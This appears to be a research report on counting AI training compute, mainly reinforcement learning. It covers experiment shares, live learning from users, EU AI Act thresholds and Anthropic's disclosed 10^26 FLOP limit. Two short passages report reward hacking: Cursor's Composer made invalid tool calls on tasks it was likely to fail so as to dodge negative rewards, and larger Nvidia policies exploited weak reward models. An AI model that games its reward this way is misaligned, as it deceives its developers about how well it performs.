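Evidence about whole projects comes mostly from company finances. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on research and development (R&D) compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released. The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from their stock-market listing documents, and OpenAI's come from press reports.

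For most of the released models, Denain and Wu started from FLOP estimates in Epoch AI's database. They converted these to GPU-hours with assumed utilisation rates and priced each hour at $1.50 to $3.00. They ran a simulation with 50,000 random draws to carry the uncertainty through to the results. If a company had released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, Denain and Wu counted the base only once.

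Companies pay for training months before a release, so the study matched each spending period with models released one quarter later.

| Company | Spending period | Release period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–December 2024 | April 2024–March 2025 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | January–December 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
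| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | October 2024–September 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final runs made up less than half of spending at all three companies. For this to be wrong, the estimates would have to be off by a factor of more than two for MiniMax and more than four for the others. The exact percentages are less certain.

The $5 billion figure for OpenAI comes from investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. GPT-4.5 accounts for about $390 million, or roughly four-fifths, of the cost of the final runs, based on the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for its chips, training time and price. Epoch AI assumed that training the o-series reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training their base models. The 9.6% is therefore weak evidence about RL.

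Excluding the training runs for MiniMax's Hailuo video models lowers its ratio from 22.6% to 12.2%. The lower figure is a lower bound because Hailuo's experiments remain in the spending total. The spending total is also uncertain, because a separate Epoch AI breakdown gives $142 million for only the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than the study gives for a full year, and the mismatch is unexplained. If the nine-month figure is correct and MiniMax spent at the same rate in late 2024, the ratio would be about 17% instead of 22.6%.

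Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it.

The study measures spending rather than FLOP. Because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. The OpenAI figure is also becoming dated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, ten times its R&D compute spending in 2024, though the 2026 figure also includes compute for serving users.

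### Why RL may need more trial runs

Developers can test many pretraining choices on small models and use scaling laws to predict the results at full size. *Olmo 3* describes the theory as less developed for post-training, especially RL, so its developers ran each stage several times with different settings. For fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 37,000 GPU-hours in total. Some of this may belong on the direct path, because they merged checkpoints afterwards. Post-training took about 9 of the project's 56 days, excluding earlier work on smaller models, where the developers had worked out the recipe.

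RL runs can also become unstable or stop early. Olmo 3's developers lost at least one of the roughly five days of RL for their first release to stability problems. *RubricEM* reports that repeated machine failures and the loss of the cluster ended the main RL run at step 1,432, and that the developers used the checkpoint from step 1,400. The run's 10,368 GPU-hours include interruptions and time waiting for outside services, but not fine-tuning, evaluation or ablations (runs that remove one part of a method to test its effect). Each 600-step ablation used 16 GPUs for about a week, so four of them would have taken more GPU-hours than the main run.

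But pretraining has similar problems. DeepSeek saw sudden jumps in prediction error while pretraining V4. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped, but the jumps kept coming back until DeepSeek changed how it trained the model.

Faulty environments are more specific to RL. In Nvidia's software-engineering tasks, an agent could have found the correct solution in the project's later history or downloaded it from the internet. Nvidia deleted the later history and blocked those downloads. If a developer discovers such a leak only after training, the policy may have learned to copy solutions, and the run may have to start again. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* doesn't report whether this happened.

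Nvidia found that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in smaller reward models, so it trained a new judge from Nemotron 3 Ultra's own fine-tuned checkpoint. It then trained the chat specialist in several rounds of RL, testing it after each round and adding data to correct the weaknesses the tests revealed. If each round continued from the last, all of them are part of the specialist's training. They count as experiments only if Nvidia discarded the resulting weights.

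Developers sometimes need to run their own trials even when another lab has published results. DeepSeek found that distillation was more stable when it compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, rather than only for the token the student wrote. In Nvidia's preliminary experiments, the fuller comparison brought no improvement and did consistently worse on some agent tasks.

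Few projects report how much RL compute went to trials. In CantoneseLLM v2, failed attempts used 31% of the RL GPU-hours. ScaleRL, a study of how RL improves with more compute, used about 400,000 GPU-hours in total, compared with 100,000 for its largest run. But the study's purpose was to run experiments, so its ratio isn't a good guide to product development.

The most detailed logs come from the development of Moshi, a speech model by the French laboratory Kyutai. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, analysed all the compute for the project, about 3 million GPU-hours. Final runs used less than 4% of it, debugging 3.9%, failed runs about 10%, and ablations and safety analyses 11%.

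The final run's share of compute varied widely between parts of the project. It was 15.5% for Moshi's text model, a fairly standard design, but only 3.9% for pretraining the new speech model and 0.9% for its post-training. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute much of the difference to novelty, since developers of standard language models can rely on years of earlier work. They also cite Morrison and colleagues' figure for Olmo 3, whose final runs took 18% of the project's compute, with some stages as low as 2%.

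Moshi's figures show that post-training can take far more experimentation, relative to its final run, than pretraining does. They are only indirect evidence about RL, because Moshi's post-training used recorded dialogue to teach it to take turns in conversation, and the study describes no RL stage.

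## How is compute counted when a model learns from its own users?

In the pipelines described so far, developers finish training a model before customers use it. A few developers now continue RL after release. The model answers customers, the developer turns their reactions into rewards, and the training software updates the weights within hours or days. Each answer used this way is a rollout, which is a reason to include its forward passes in the training total. But the developer would have run them anyway to serve the customer, which is a reason to leave them out.

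### Systems that learn from live use

The best-documented commercial example is Composer, a coding agent from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on live use. Cursor first used the method on Tab, its model for suggesting edits as a programmer types. Jackson and colleagues call the method highly effective for Tab but give no figures.

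For Composer, each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights and runs the new version through its evaluation suites. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the training data close to on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the same, or nearly the same, weights that are being updated.

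Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. The rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. These changes are small, and Cursor's post gives no error margins. Cursor says it uses live traffic because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Live traffic also saves the compute needed to simulate a user.

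At one cycle every five hours, Cursor could complete 144 cycles in a 30-day month. At two billion tokens per cycle, that would be 288 billion tokens. The number used in gradient updates may be smaller, since the post describes the tokens Cursor collects, not the ones it trains on.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one of several similar published designs, an open-source system that serves a model to users and trains it at the same time. The message after each answer shows how the answer turned out. For example, the user may repeat the question, or a test may pass. A judge reads the answer and the reaction and votes several times on whether the answer was good. If the reaction contains a correction, the judge also writes a hint. The model then recomputes the token probabilities of its answer with the hint in context, and the trainer uses them as a target. In tests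 with simulated users, the model adapted to a user's preferences in about ten sessions.

Live traffic usually provides only one answer per request, so GRPO has no group to compare it with. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that learns from these single rollouts, which it collects through a chat interface and stores for replay. Developers also usually lack access to the user's environment and receive feedback as text instead of scores, according to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026). *Position* (2026) notes that RL agents typically stop learning once deployed, and argues for more learning after release.

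### Stored conversations

Compute is easier to count when a developer stores conversations and uses them in a later training run. Cursor and SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on data that included trillions of tokens of Cursor users' interactions with code and software tools, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. The text already existed, so learning to predict it takes 6N FLOP per token, as in pretraining, where N is the number of active parameters. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, one pass over two trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

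Stored conversations can also supply prompts for ordinary RL. Meta used them this way for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). It developed 15 versions of the model, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. For RL, Meta took part of a logged conversation, had the policy write a new reply and scored it with a reward model. Users never saw these replies, so the usual 8N per generated token applies, plus the compute for processing the conversation history.

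Users' reactions had a smaller role in this process than in Cursor's. Meta trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but used the predictions only to select fine-tuning examples. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences. Some candidate answers for fine-tuning came from models with 405 billion parameters, which need nearly six times as much compute per token as the 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released. Meta generated those answers only for training, so the compute used to generate them belongs in any count that includes contributing branches.

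Microsoft used a similar method for GitHub Copilot. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a first phase of RL with 65,914 examples, many of them from recorded editing data. The policy wrote eight new rollouts per example, and a judge and a set of rules graded them. One pass through the examples would produce about 527,000 rollouts, none of which went to a customer. Live users took part only in A/B tests of the trained models.

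Live learning differs from these cases because the trainer uses the same answers that the model gave to customers. The delay between answering and training matters less. If a developer stores a model's answers for a week and then uses them as rollouts to update the same model, the forward passes still served both customers and training.

### Three ways to count a month of live learning

Suppose a model with N = 100 billion active parameters serves 1 trillion tokens in a month, and the trainer uses 2% of them (20 billion) once each. Serving takes 2N FLOP per token and the update takes 6N. The GPU-hours below assume H100s at 30% utilisation for updates and 8% for serving. The serving figure is higher than it would be for generation in an RL run because a busy service can keep its batches fuller.

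| What counts as training | FLOP per month | GPU-hours per month |
|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 1.2 × 10²² | 11,000 |
| Updates, plus serving the tokens used in them | 1.6 × 10²² | 25,000 |
| Updates, plus all serving | 2.1 × 10²³ | 713,000 |

The highest FLOP figure is 18 times the lowest, and the highest GPU-hour figure is 63 times the lowest. These gaps shrink as the trainer uses more of the traffic. If it used half the tokens, the three FLOP totals would be 3 × 10²³, 4 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²³.

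The argument for counting only the updates is that the developer added only those in order to learn, since customers needed the answers anyway. But the same training would then count as 8N per token in a simulated environment and 6N with live customers. A developer could lower its reported compute by a quarter by replacing simulated tasks with customers' tasks.

Counting the serving compute for the training tokens as training compute removes this difference, but the same compute is also part of the company's inference total. An analyst who adds training and inference together should subtract the 4 × 10²¹ FLOP counted twice.

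Analysts count discarded rollouts in ordinary RL, which gives some support for counting all serving. The general formula from earlier, N × T × (2 + 6fr), gives the all-serving figure if T is 1 trillion, f is 0.02 and r is 1. The European Commission (2025) also counts discarded synthetic data in its guidelines on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those 10.

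Customer traffic is different because the developer would have served the other 98% of the tokens even if it had trained on none. A total that counts all serving also depends on the product's popularity. If traffic doubled and the trainer still used 20 billion tokens, this total would rise to 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP without any additional training. According to *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), inference already uses more compute than training, so including all of it could more than double a model's total.

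When measuring RL compute, it is probably best to count the updates and the serving of the tokens used in them, and to report all other serving separately. This treats a rollout the same way whether or not a customer received it. However, if a developer gives away access to an experimental version mainly to collect feedback, all of that serving should count, because it wouldn't have happened otherwise.

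The total also includes any other work done only for learning, which can take more compute than the updates. In the example, a judge as large as the policy would add 2.0 × 10²² FLOP if it read the 20 billion tokens five times without a cache. If it instead read the whole trillion tokens once to choose the best 2%, it would add 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP, as much as serving them took. A smaller model needs much less compute for this selection. Nie and colleagues used a model with about 1 billion parameters to help choose a varied set of conversations, and a model of that size takes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to read a trillion tokens.

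The number of tokens used in training can also change with the developer's filtering rules. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by training on those examples as failures. Tokens that had counted only as serving then also counted toward training, even if traffic stayed the same. In OpenClaw-RL, requests for supporting work such as organising the agent's memory never enter training, so a developer can't assume that the trainer uses every token in a conversation.

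Reported traffic figures can overstate compute because services often include cached input in the number of tokens they serve, although the model doesn't process it again. If 80% of the trillion tokens came from a cache and the updates still covered 20 billion, the all-serving total would fall from 2.1 × 10²³ to 5.2 × 10²² FLOP.

### When does an updated model need its own total?

A model that keeps learning has no final run, so its compute total rises for as long as the updates continue. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its main pretraining run, including changes after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. But the AI Act describes cumulative training compute as covering work to improve a model "prior to deployment", which, read literally, would exclude learning from live use.

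If the example model trained on 15 trillion tokens before release, its pretraining took 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The next table shows how long live learning would take to bring the total to 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

| What counts as training | FLOP added per year | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 1.4 × 10²³ | 6.9 years |
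| Updates, plus serving the tokens used in them | 1.9 × 10²³ | 5.2 years |
| Updates, plus all serving | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 months |

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. They recommend counting all compute that contributes directly to parameter updates in deployed models. This wording clearly covers the updates themselves. It could also be read to cover the forward pass that generated a customer's answer, because that answer determines what the model learns from.

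As with models that share a base, the solution is to log runs instead of models. If each entry includes the cycle's starting checkpoint, the developer can calculate a total for any version on any date. Treating every checkpoint as a new model would avoid an endless total but create a worse problem. At Cursor's fastest pace, there would be 144 new models a month, and nearly all the compute in each one's total would be the same pretraining.

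The starting checkpoint matters because some updates are discarded. If a version fails Cursor's tests and training resumes from the previous one, the compute for the failed update counts toward the whole project but not the direct path. If training instead continues from the failed version and corrects it, that compute counts toward both.

The same applies on a larger scale when a developer replaces a product. Cursor reports that Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both build on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. If Cursor trained Composer 2.5 from the original Kimi weights, its weights don't include any live updates made to Composer 2, and the compute for those updates shouldn't count toward its direct-path total. Those updates may still have helped indirectly, for example by producing better conversations to train on.

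Under a separate rule, described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, a third of pretraining is 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Live learning would pass that level in about 14 months if all serving counted, but only after more than 15 years if just the updates and the serving of the tokens used in them counted.

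### Chips that serve customers and generate rollouts

A developer can also use the same chips to serve customers at busy times and to generate ordinary RL rollouts when demand is low. Each forward pass then has only one purpose, but the GPU-hours have to be divided between the two uses. Counting all the hours on chips the developer owns could include other companies' work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on the same computing capacity that it leases to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

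A method in the Commission's guidelines suits chips that switch between serving and training at known times. The developer converts GPU-hours to FLOP separately for each period, using that period's utilisation, then adds up the FLOP from the training periods. Suppose 1,000 H100s serve customers for 16 hours a day at 8% utilisation and generate rollouts for the other 8 hours at 3%. The rollouts take 8,000 GPU-hours and 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Applying the day's average utilisation of 6.3% to those hours would give 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, about twice the true figure.

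GPU-hours can't be divided by time period when a chip decodes customers' answers and rollouts in the same batch. Suppose a batch holds 100 customer requests and 50 rollouts. The FLOP are easy to divide, because each token takes about 2N FLOP whoever it is for. Dividing the GPU-hours in the same proportion assigns a third of them to the rollouts. But if the rollouts fill spare places in a batch that the chip had to run anyway, they add almost no time, so an analyst who counts only the extra hours would assign them close to zero. Dividing by tokens is more consistent, because it doesn't depend on which job the developer regards as the main one.

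In live learning, the developer can't label a token's purpose when the model writes it. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and they expect delays of several hours as agents take on longer tasks. The serving log therefore needs to keep each request's identifier, model version and number of processed tokens until the trainer has either used or rejected the answer. A newer version may be serving customers by then, but the forward passes should still be recorded under the version that ran them, and the update under the version it produced.

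## What have closed developers said about the scale of their RL?

Closed developers rarely publish the step counts, answer lengths and GPU-hours that outsiders use to estimate RL compute for open-weight models. They have instead shared a chart showing a tenfold gap, a range of dollar amounts, comparisons with pretraining and, in December 2026, an upper limit on total compute. None of these gives RL compute in FLOP, but each narrows the range of plausible values.

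### OpenAI's chart of o1 and o3

OpenAI's livestream launching o3 in April 2025 included a chart of AIME scores against training compute. The final version of o3 had ten times the compute of the final o1, released four months earlier. The presenters did not say which training stages the compute covered or how OpenAI had measured it. Epoch AI argued in its article on how far reasoning training could grow that the axis most likely shows only RL compute.

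Its main evidence is the first version of o1 on the chart, which had about 1/10,000 of o3's compute but still scored around 25%. If the axis showed total compute and o3's total was 10²⁶ FLOP, that early o1 would have had 10²² FLOP for everything including pretraining, about 0.3% of what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took. A model with so little training would be unlikely to solve competition problems that most frontier models struggled with until late 2024. OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 from barely started pretraining runs. If the axis shows RL compute, the points can be checkpoints from RL on a finished base model.

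Data from November 2026 supports this reading. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any RL. The loss was about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, and 0.902 for o3, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). GPT-4.5, which had a far larger pretraining run, reached 0.876. If OpenAI had put most of a tenfold increase in compute into pretraining, o3's loss should have fallen by much more than 0.002.

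Even so, a tenfold increase in RL compute could have raised total compute by a little or a lot. If o1's RL used 1% as much compute as its pretraining, o3's used 10%, and total compute rose by 9%. If o1's RL already used 10%, o3's used as much as pretraining, and the total rose by 82%.

Epoch AI suggested DeepSeek-R1 as a baseline for o1 because the two had similar benchmark scores. Epoch's original estimate for R1 was 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which would put o3's RL at ten times that, or 6 × 10²⁴. The recount from DeepSeek's later disclosure gives 1.3 × 10²² for R1-Zero, which would put o3's RL at 1.3 × 10²³. Both o3 figures are rough guesses, since o1 was probably a larger model than R1 and OpenAI may have trained it more or less efficiently. A low starting point would fit Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which says such large RL scale-ups were feasible because they started from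 a very low base.

Epoch AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company measures training compute for reasoning models, so the unit is uncertain too. If OpenAI counted GPU-hours, and utilisation fell as answers grew longer, a tenfold increase in GPU-hours would mean a less than tenfold increase in FLOP.

### Amodei's dollar figures

In January 2025, shortly after the release of DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on RL. "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains," he wrote, in a passage quoted by Epoch AI. He added that companies were working quickly to raise this spending to "hundreds of millions and billions".

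Epoch AI was unsure whether the two small figures described particular models or were just an illustration. Amodei was presumably guessing about other companies' models from Anthropic's own experience. DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 for turning V3 into R1 falls within the range. Amodei also said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so $1 million of RL would have been a few percent of that.

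At $2 per H100-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, which is 8.9 × 10²² to 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP at 5–20% utilisation. Epoch AI instead scaled up from DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost about $6 million. At that rate, hundreds of millions of dollars would buy about 10²⁶ FLOP or more. But V3's price reflects the higher utilisation of pretraining. At 5–20% utilisation, a $300 million RL run would use between 2.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

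The larger amounts may also cover more than one run, since a company's spending on RL could include experiments, abandoned attempts and purchased environments. If Amodei meant all of these, a developer could spend a billion dollars a year on RL without any single run costing nearly that much.

### Comparisons with pretraining at xAI and Cursor

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025. It said that it had used about ten times as much RL compute as for Grok 3, which brought RL up to the scale of pretraining. If the two models had similar pretraining runs, these claims together imply that Grok 3's RL took about a tenth as much compute as its pretraining.

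The comparison with pretraining depends heavily on the unit. If xAI meant FLOP, RL was about half of Grok 4's training compute. If it meant GPU-hours, RL's share of FLOP was lower. With pretraining at 30% utilisation and RL at 5–20%, equal GPU-hours would make RL 14–40% of total FLOP.

Outsiders soon used the launch as evidence of a wider trend. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* judged that RL had almost caught up with pretraining in Grok 4 and possibly in GPT-5. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025), which introduced ScaleRL, cites xAI's announcement and Epoch AI's article to support the statement that RL is becoming the new scaling frontier.

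Cursor made a stronger claim in early 2026, when it said that post-training for Composer 1.5 had used more compute than pretraining the base model. If the count is in FLOP, post-training was over half of the total. But post-training can include fine-tuning and further training on code as well as RL, so RL alone may have been less than half. Cursor also gave no absolute amount. Pretraining a base model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer could exceed that with an RL run far smaller than the largest training runs.

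Cursor's launch graphic for a later version, Composer 2.5, attributed about 85% of the model's total compute to additional training and RL, according to *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, a post by Creeta on a developers' site. The graphic, from May 2026, leaves 15% for the base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so the additional work would have taken about 5.7 times as much compute as the base.

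That 85% is an upper limit on the RL share, because Cursor's recipe for the previous version, Composer 2, began with continued pretraining on a large, mostly code dataset. If the percentages describe GPU-hours rather than FLOP, and all of the additional work was RL at 5% utilisation, RL's share of FLOP would be about 49%. Cursor did not pretrain the base model, Kimi K2.5, so the figure for the base presumably comes from Moonshot's publications or from an estimate.

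In the same announcement, Cursor said it was working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch, using "10x more total compute". If the base model, Kimi K2.5, was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters, its pretraining would have taken 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. All of Composer 2.5 would then have taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the new model would take about 3.8 × 10²⁶. If the tenfold increase is relative to Cursor's own additional training, the new model would take 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both figures for the new model include an unknown amount of pretraining, so neither is an estimate of its RL compute.

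### Anthropic's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP

The most informative statement about recent models came from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote on X on December 4, 2026, that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses to train its models. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish acknowledged a competitive disadvantage to publishing this, but thought the matter had become too important to keep secret.

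On the same day, Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article by another co-founder, Jared Kaplan. It discusses which measurements could help developers decide when to slow down. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the 10²⁶ figure to Kaplan's article, while the Chinese reports attribute it to McCandlish's post.

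Kaplan and McCandlish, the first two names on the 2020 paper that supplied the 6ND formula, now regard total training compute as a poor guide to capability. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that better algorithms account for most recent progress. A developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The disclosure also supports Anthropic's case for lowering the legal thresholds that some US states set at that level.

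The limit constrains RL only if it includes RL. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that McCandlish clarified on X that the figure does include post-training and RL. Kaplan's article, as 机器之心 summarises it, is less clear. It gives experiments, synthetic data and RL as reasons why compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, even though the FLOP of a single run no longer indicate capability. This probably describes a company's total compute use, including RL trials and RL for models that the company never releases, though it could mean that RL falls outside the single run. McCandlish's reported answer addresses the question directly, so the limit probably covers at least the RL in each model's final run.

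### What the limit leaves open

"Most" could mean just over half. If Anthropic released 11 models in the year, the claim would be true with six below the limit, even if the other five were far above it. The word "released" also leaves out internal models. Anthropic's loss chart includes three, from August, September and November, and the November model has a lower loss than any released Claude model.

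It is also unclear how Anthropic counts compute for a model built on an earlier one. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong writer who estimates the size of frontier models, suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI both continue pretraining older base models. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Anthropic then added 5 × 10²⁵ for the next release. The second model's total would be 1.3 × 10²⁶, but the new compute alone would be well below the limit. The compute "used" to train a model more naturally means the total, though a company that tracks its work run by run might count differently.

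Number formats can also change a compute estimate. Some developers, such as DeepSeek, weight operations by format, while others work from chip-hours and have to choose a peak speed. The 8-bit peak is usually twice the 16-bit peak, but Nesov gives a ratio of 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. If utilisation is measured against one peak and multiplied by the other, the estimate will be off by the same ratio.

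The next table applies several counting rules to an invented model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of RL updates. The trainer uses every rollout once, so generating the rollouts takes 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A judge as large as the policy reads each rollout once, which takes another 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The RL for a set of specialist teachers takes as much compute as the main RL run, including its judge.

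| What the developer counts | Total | Below 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and RL updates | 9.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Same, plus generating the rollouts | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Same, plus the judge | 1.10 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Same, plus RL for the specialist teachers | 1.50 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Pretraining, updates and rollouts, with 8-bit pretraining counted at half | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

These choices matter much more for a model near the limit than for the models that used "considerably less", unless most of those models' RL took place in teachers or other runs that weren't counted.

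The statement almost certainly excludes experiments, because it concerns the training of individual models. Anthropic's spending gives some sense of how much compute that leaves out. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development. At 30% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 94 million H100-hours and costs about $190 million, so the research and development share would pay for over 20 such runs. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone.

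This comparison is only approximate, because Anthropic uses several kinds of chips and may pay different prices. It also assumes the same utilisation as in pretraining. If all 10²⁶ FLOP were RL at 5% utilisation, they would cost about $1.1 billion, and the same budget would cover only about four runs. The spending could therefore reflect many experiments, inefficient RL, large unreleased models, or a combination of these.

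Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of research and development compute in one week of July, and research led by AI took about 12%. Neither percentage separates RL from pretraining.

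### What the limit implies about RL

If Anthropic counts both pretraining and RL in full, a Claude model below the limit used less than 10²⁶ FLOP on the two together. RL could be a small or large share of that total. It would be about 5% for a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and 5 × 10²⁴ of RL, and about 67% for one with 3 × 10²⁵ of pretraining and 6 × 10²⁵ of RL.

The limit helps in interpreting Amodei's forecast that RL spending would reach "hundreds of millions and billions". At $2 per H100-hour and 5–20% utilisation, $1 billion buys between 8.9 × 10²⁵ and 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An RL run at that price would fit under the limit only at the lowest utilisation, and even then would leave little room for pretraining. The RL in the final run of most 2026 Claude models therefore probably cost less than $1 billion per model. A $200 million RL stage would use 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 7.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which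 fits comfortably under the limit.

None of this applies directly to other companies. IT之家 reports that McCandlish does not know how much compute other developers use but believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do. If that is correct, models of similar ability from OpenAI or Google may have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

### How outside estimates changed

Before the disclosure, Nesov had estimated that pretraining the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the limit. Nesov based the estimate partly on the prices and profit margins of AI services, which indicate how many active parameters a company can afford to run per token, given an assumption about how efficiently it uses its chips. Nesov then multiplied the number of parameters by an assumed number of training tokens per parameter.

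After McCandlish's post, Nesov revised several assumptions at once. Nesov now assumes a serving efficiency of about 40% instead of 60–70%, which implies a smaller model. The last row of the table comes from applying 6ND to the two rows above it.

| Assumption for Opus 4 models | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used for training, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
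| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Pretraining compute | 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The revised guess is about a quarter of the old one. Half as many chips, each running at half speed because of the 16-bit format, would perform a quarter of the operations in the same time, so the assumptions are consistent with one another. But Nesov chose them to fit the disclosure, and other assumptions would fit too, such as a larger model with fewer tokens.

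If the revised pretraining figure is right and the limit includes RL, Opus 4 models used less than 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for RL, which would be at most 37% of their pretraining compute, or 27% of the total. The bound would be higher if pretraining used less compute than Nesov now thinks.

Nesov still expects some Claude models to be above the limit. McCandlish's wording is consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 having used more, while most of the Opus 4 models and possibly Opus 5.0 used less. Nesov's earlier post, *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, estimated 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model that was probably Mythos 5. The December reply uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5.0. Nesov's guess for the larger model that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 fell from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. All of these figures are for pretraining, so the revisions give no new estimate of RL compute.

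Others on LessWrong were more concerned about what the limit means for international agreements. backslashN called it bad news for proposals to slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than assumed in one such proposal. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Nesov estimated that training methods introduced in 2026 make compute about three times as effective, so matching Fable 5.0 would still take around 10²⁶ FLOP. At 30% utilisation, that would occupy 40,000 H100s for more than three months.

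### Loss curves in place of compute

OpenAI's main disclosure of late 2026 was about the quality of its base models, not the compute used to train them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the data as losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unpublished text from OpenAI's own code. The loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More compute, better algorithms or better data could each produce such a fall, so the losses don't show how much compute OpenAI used for pretraining, let alone RL.

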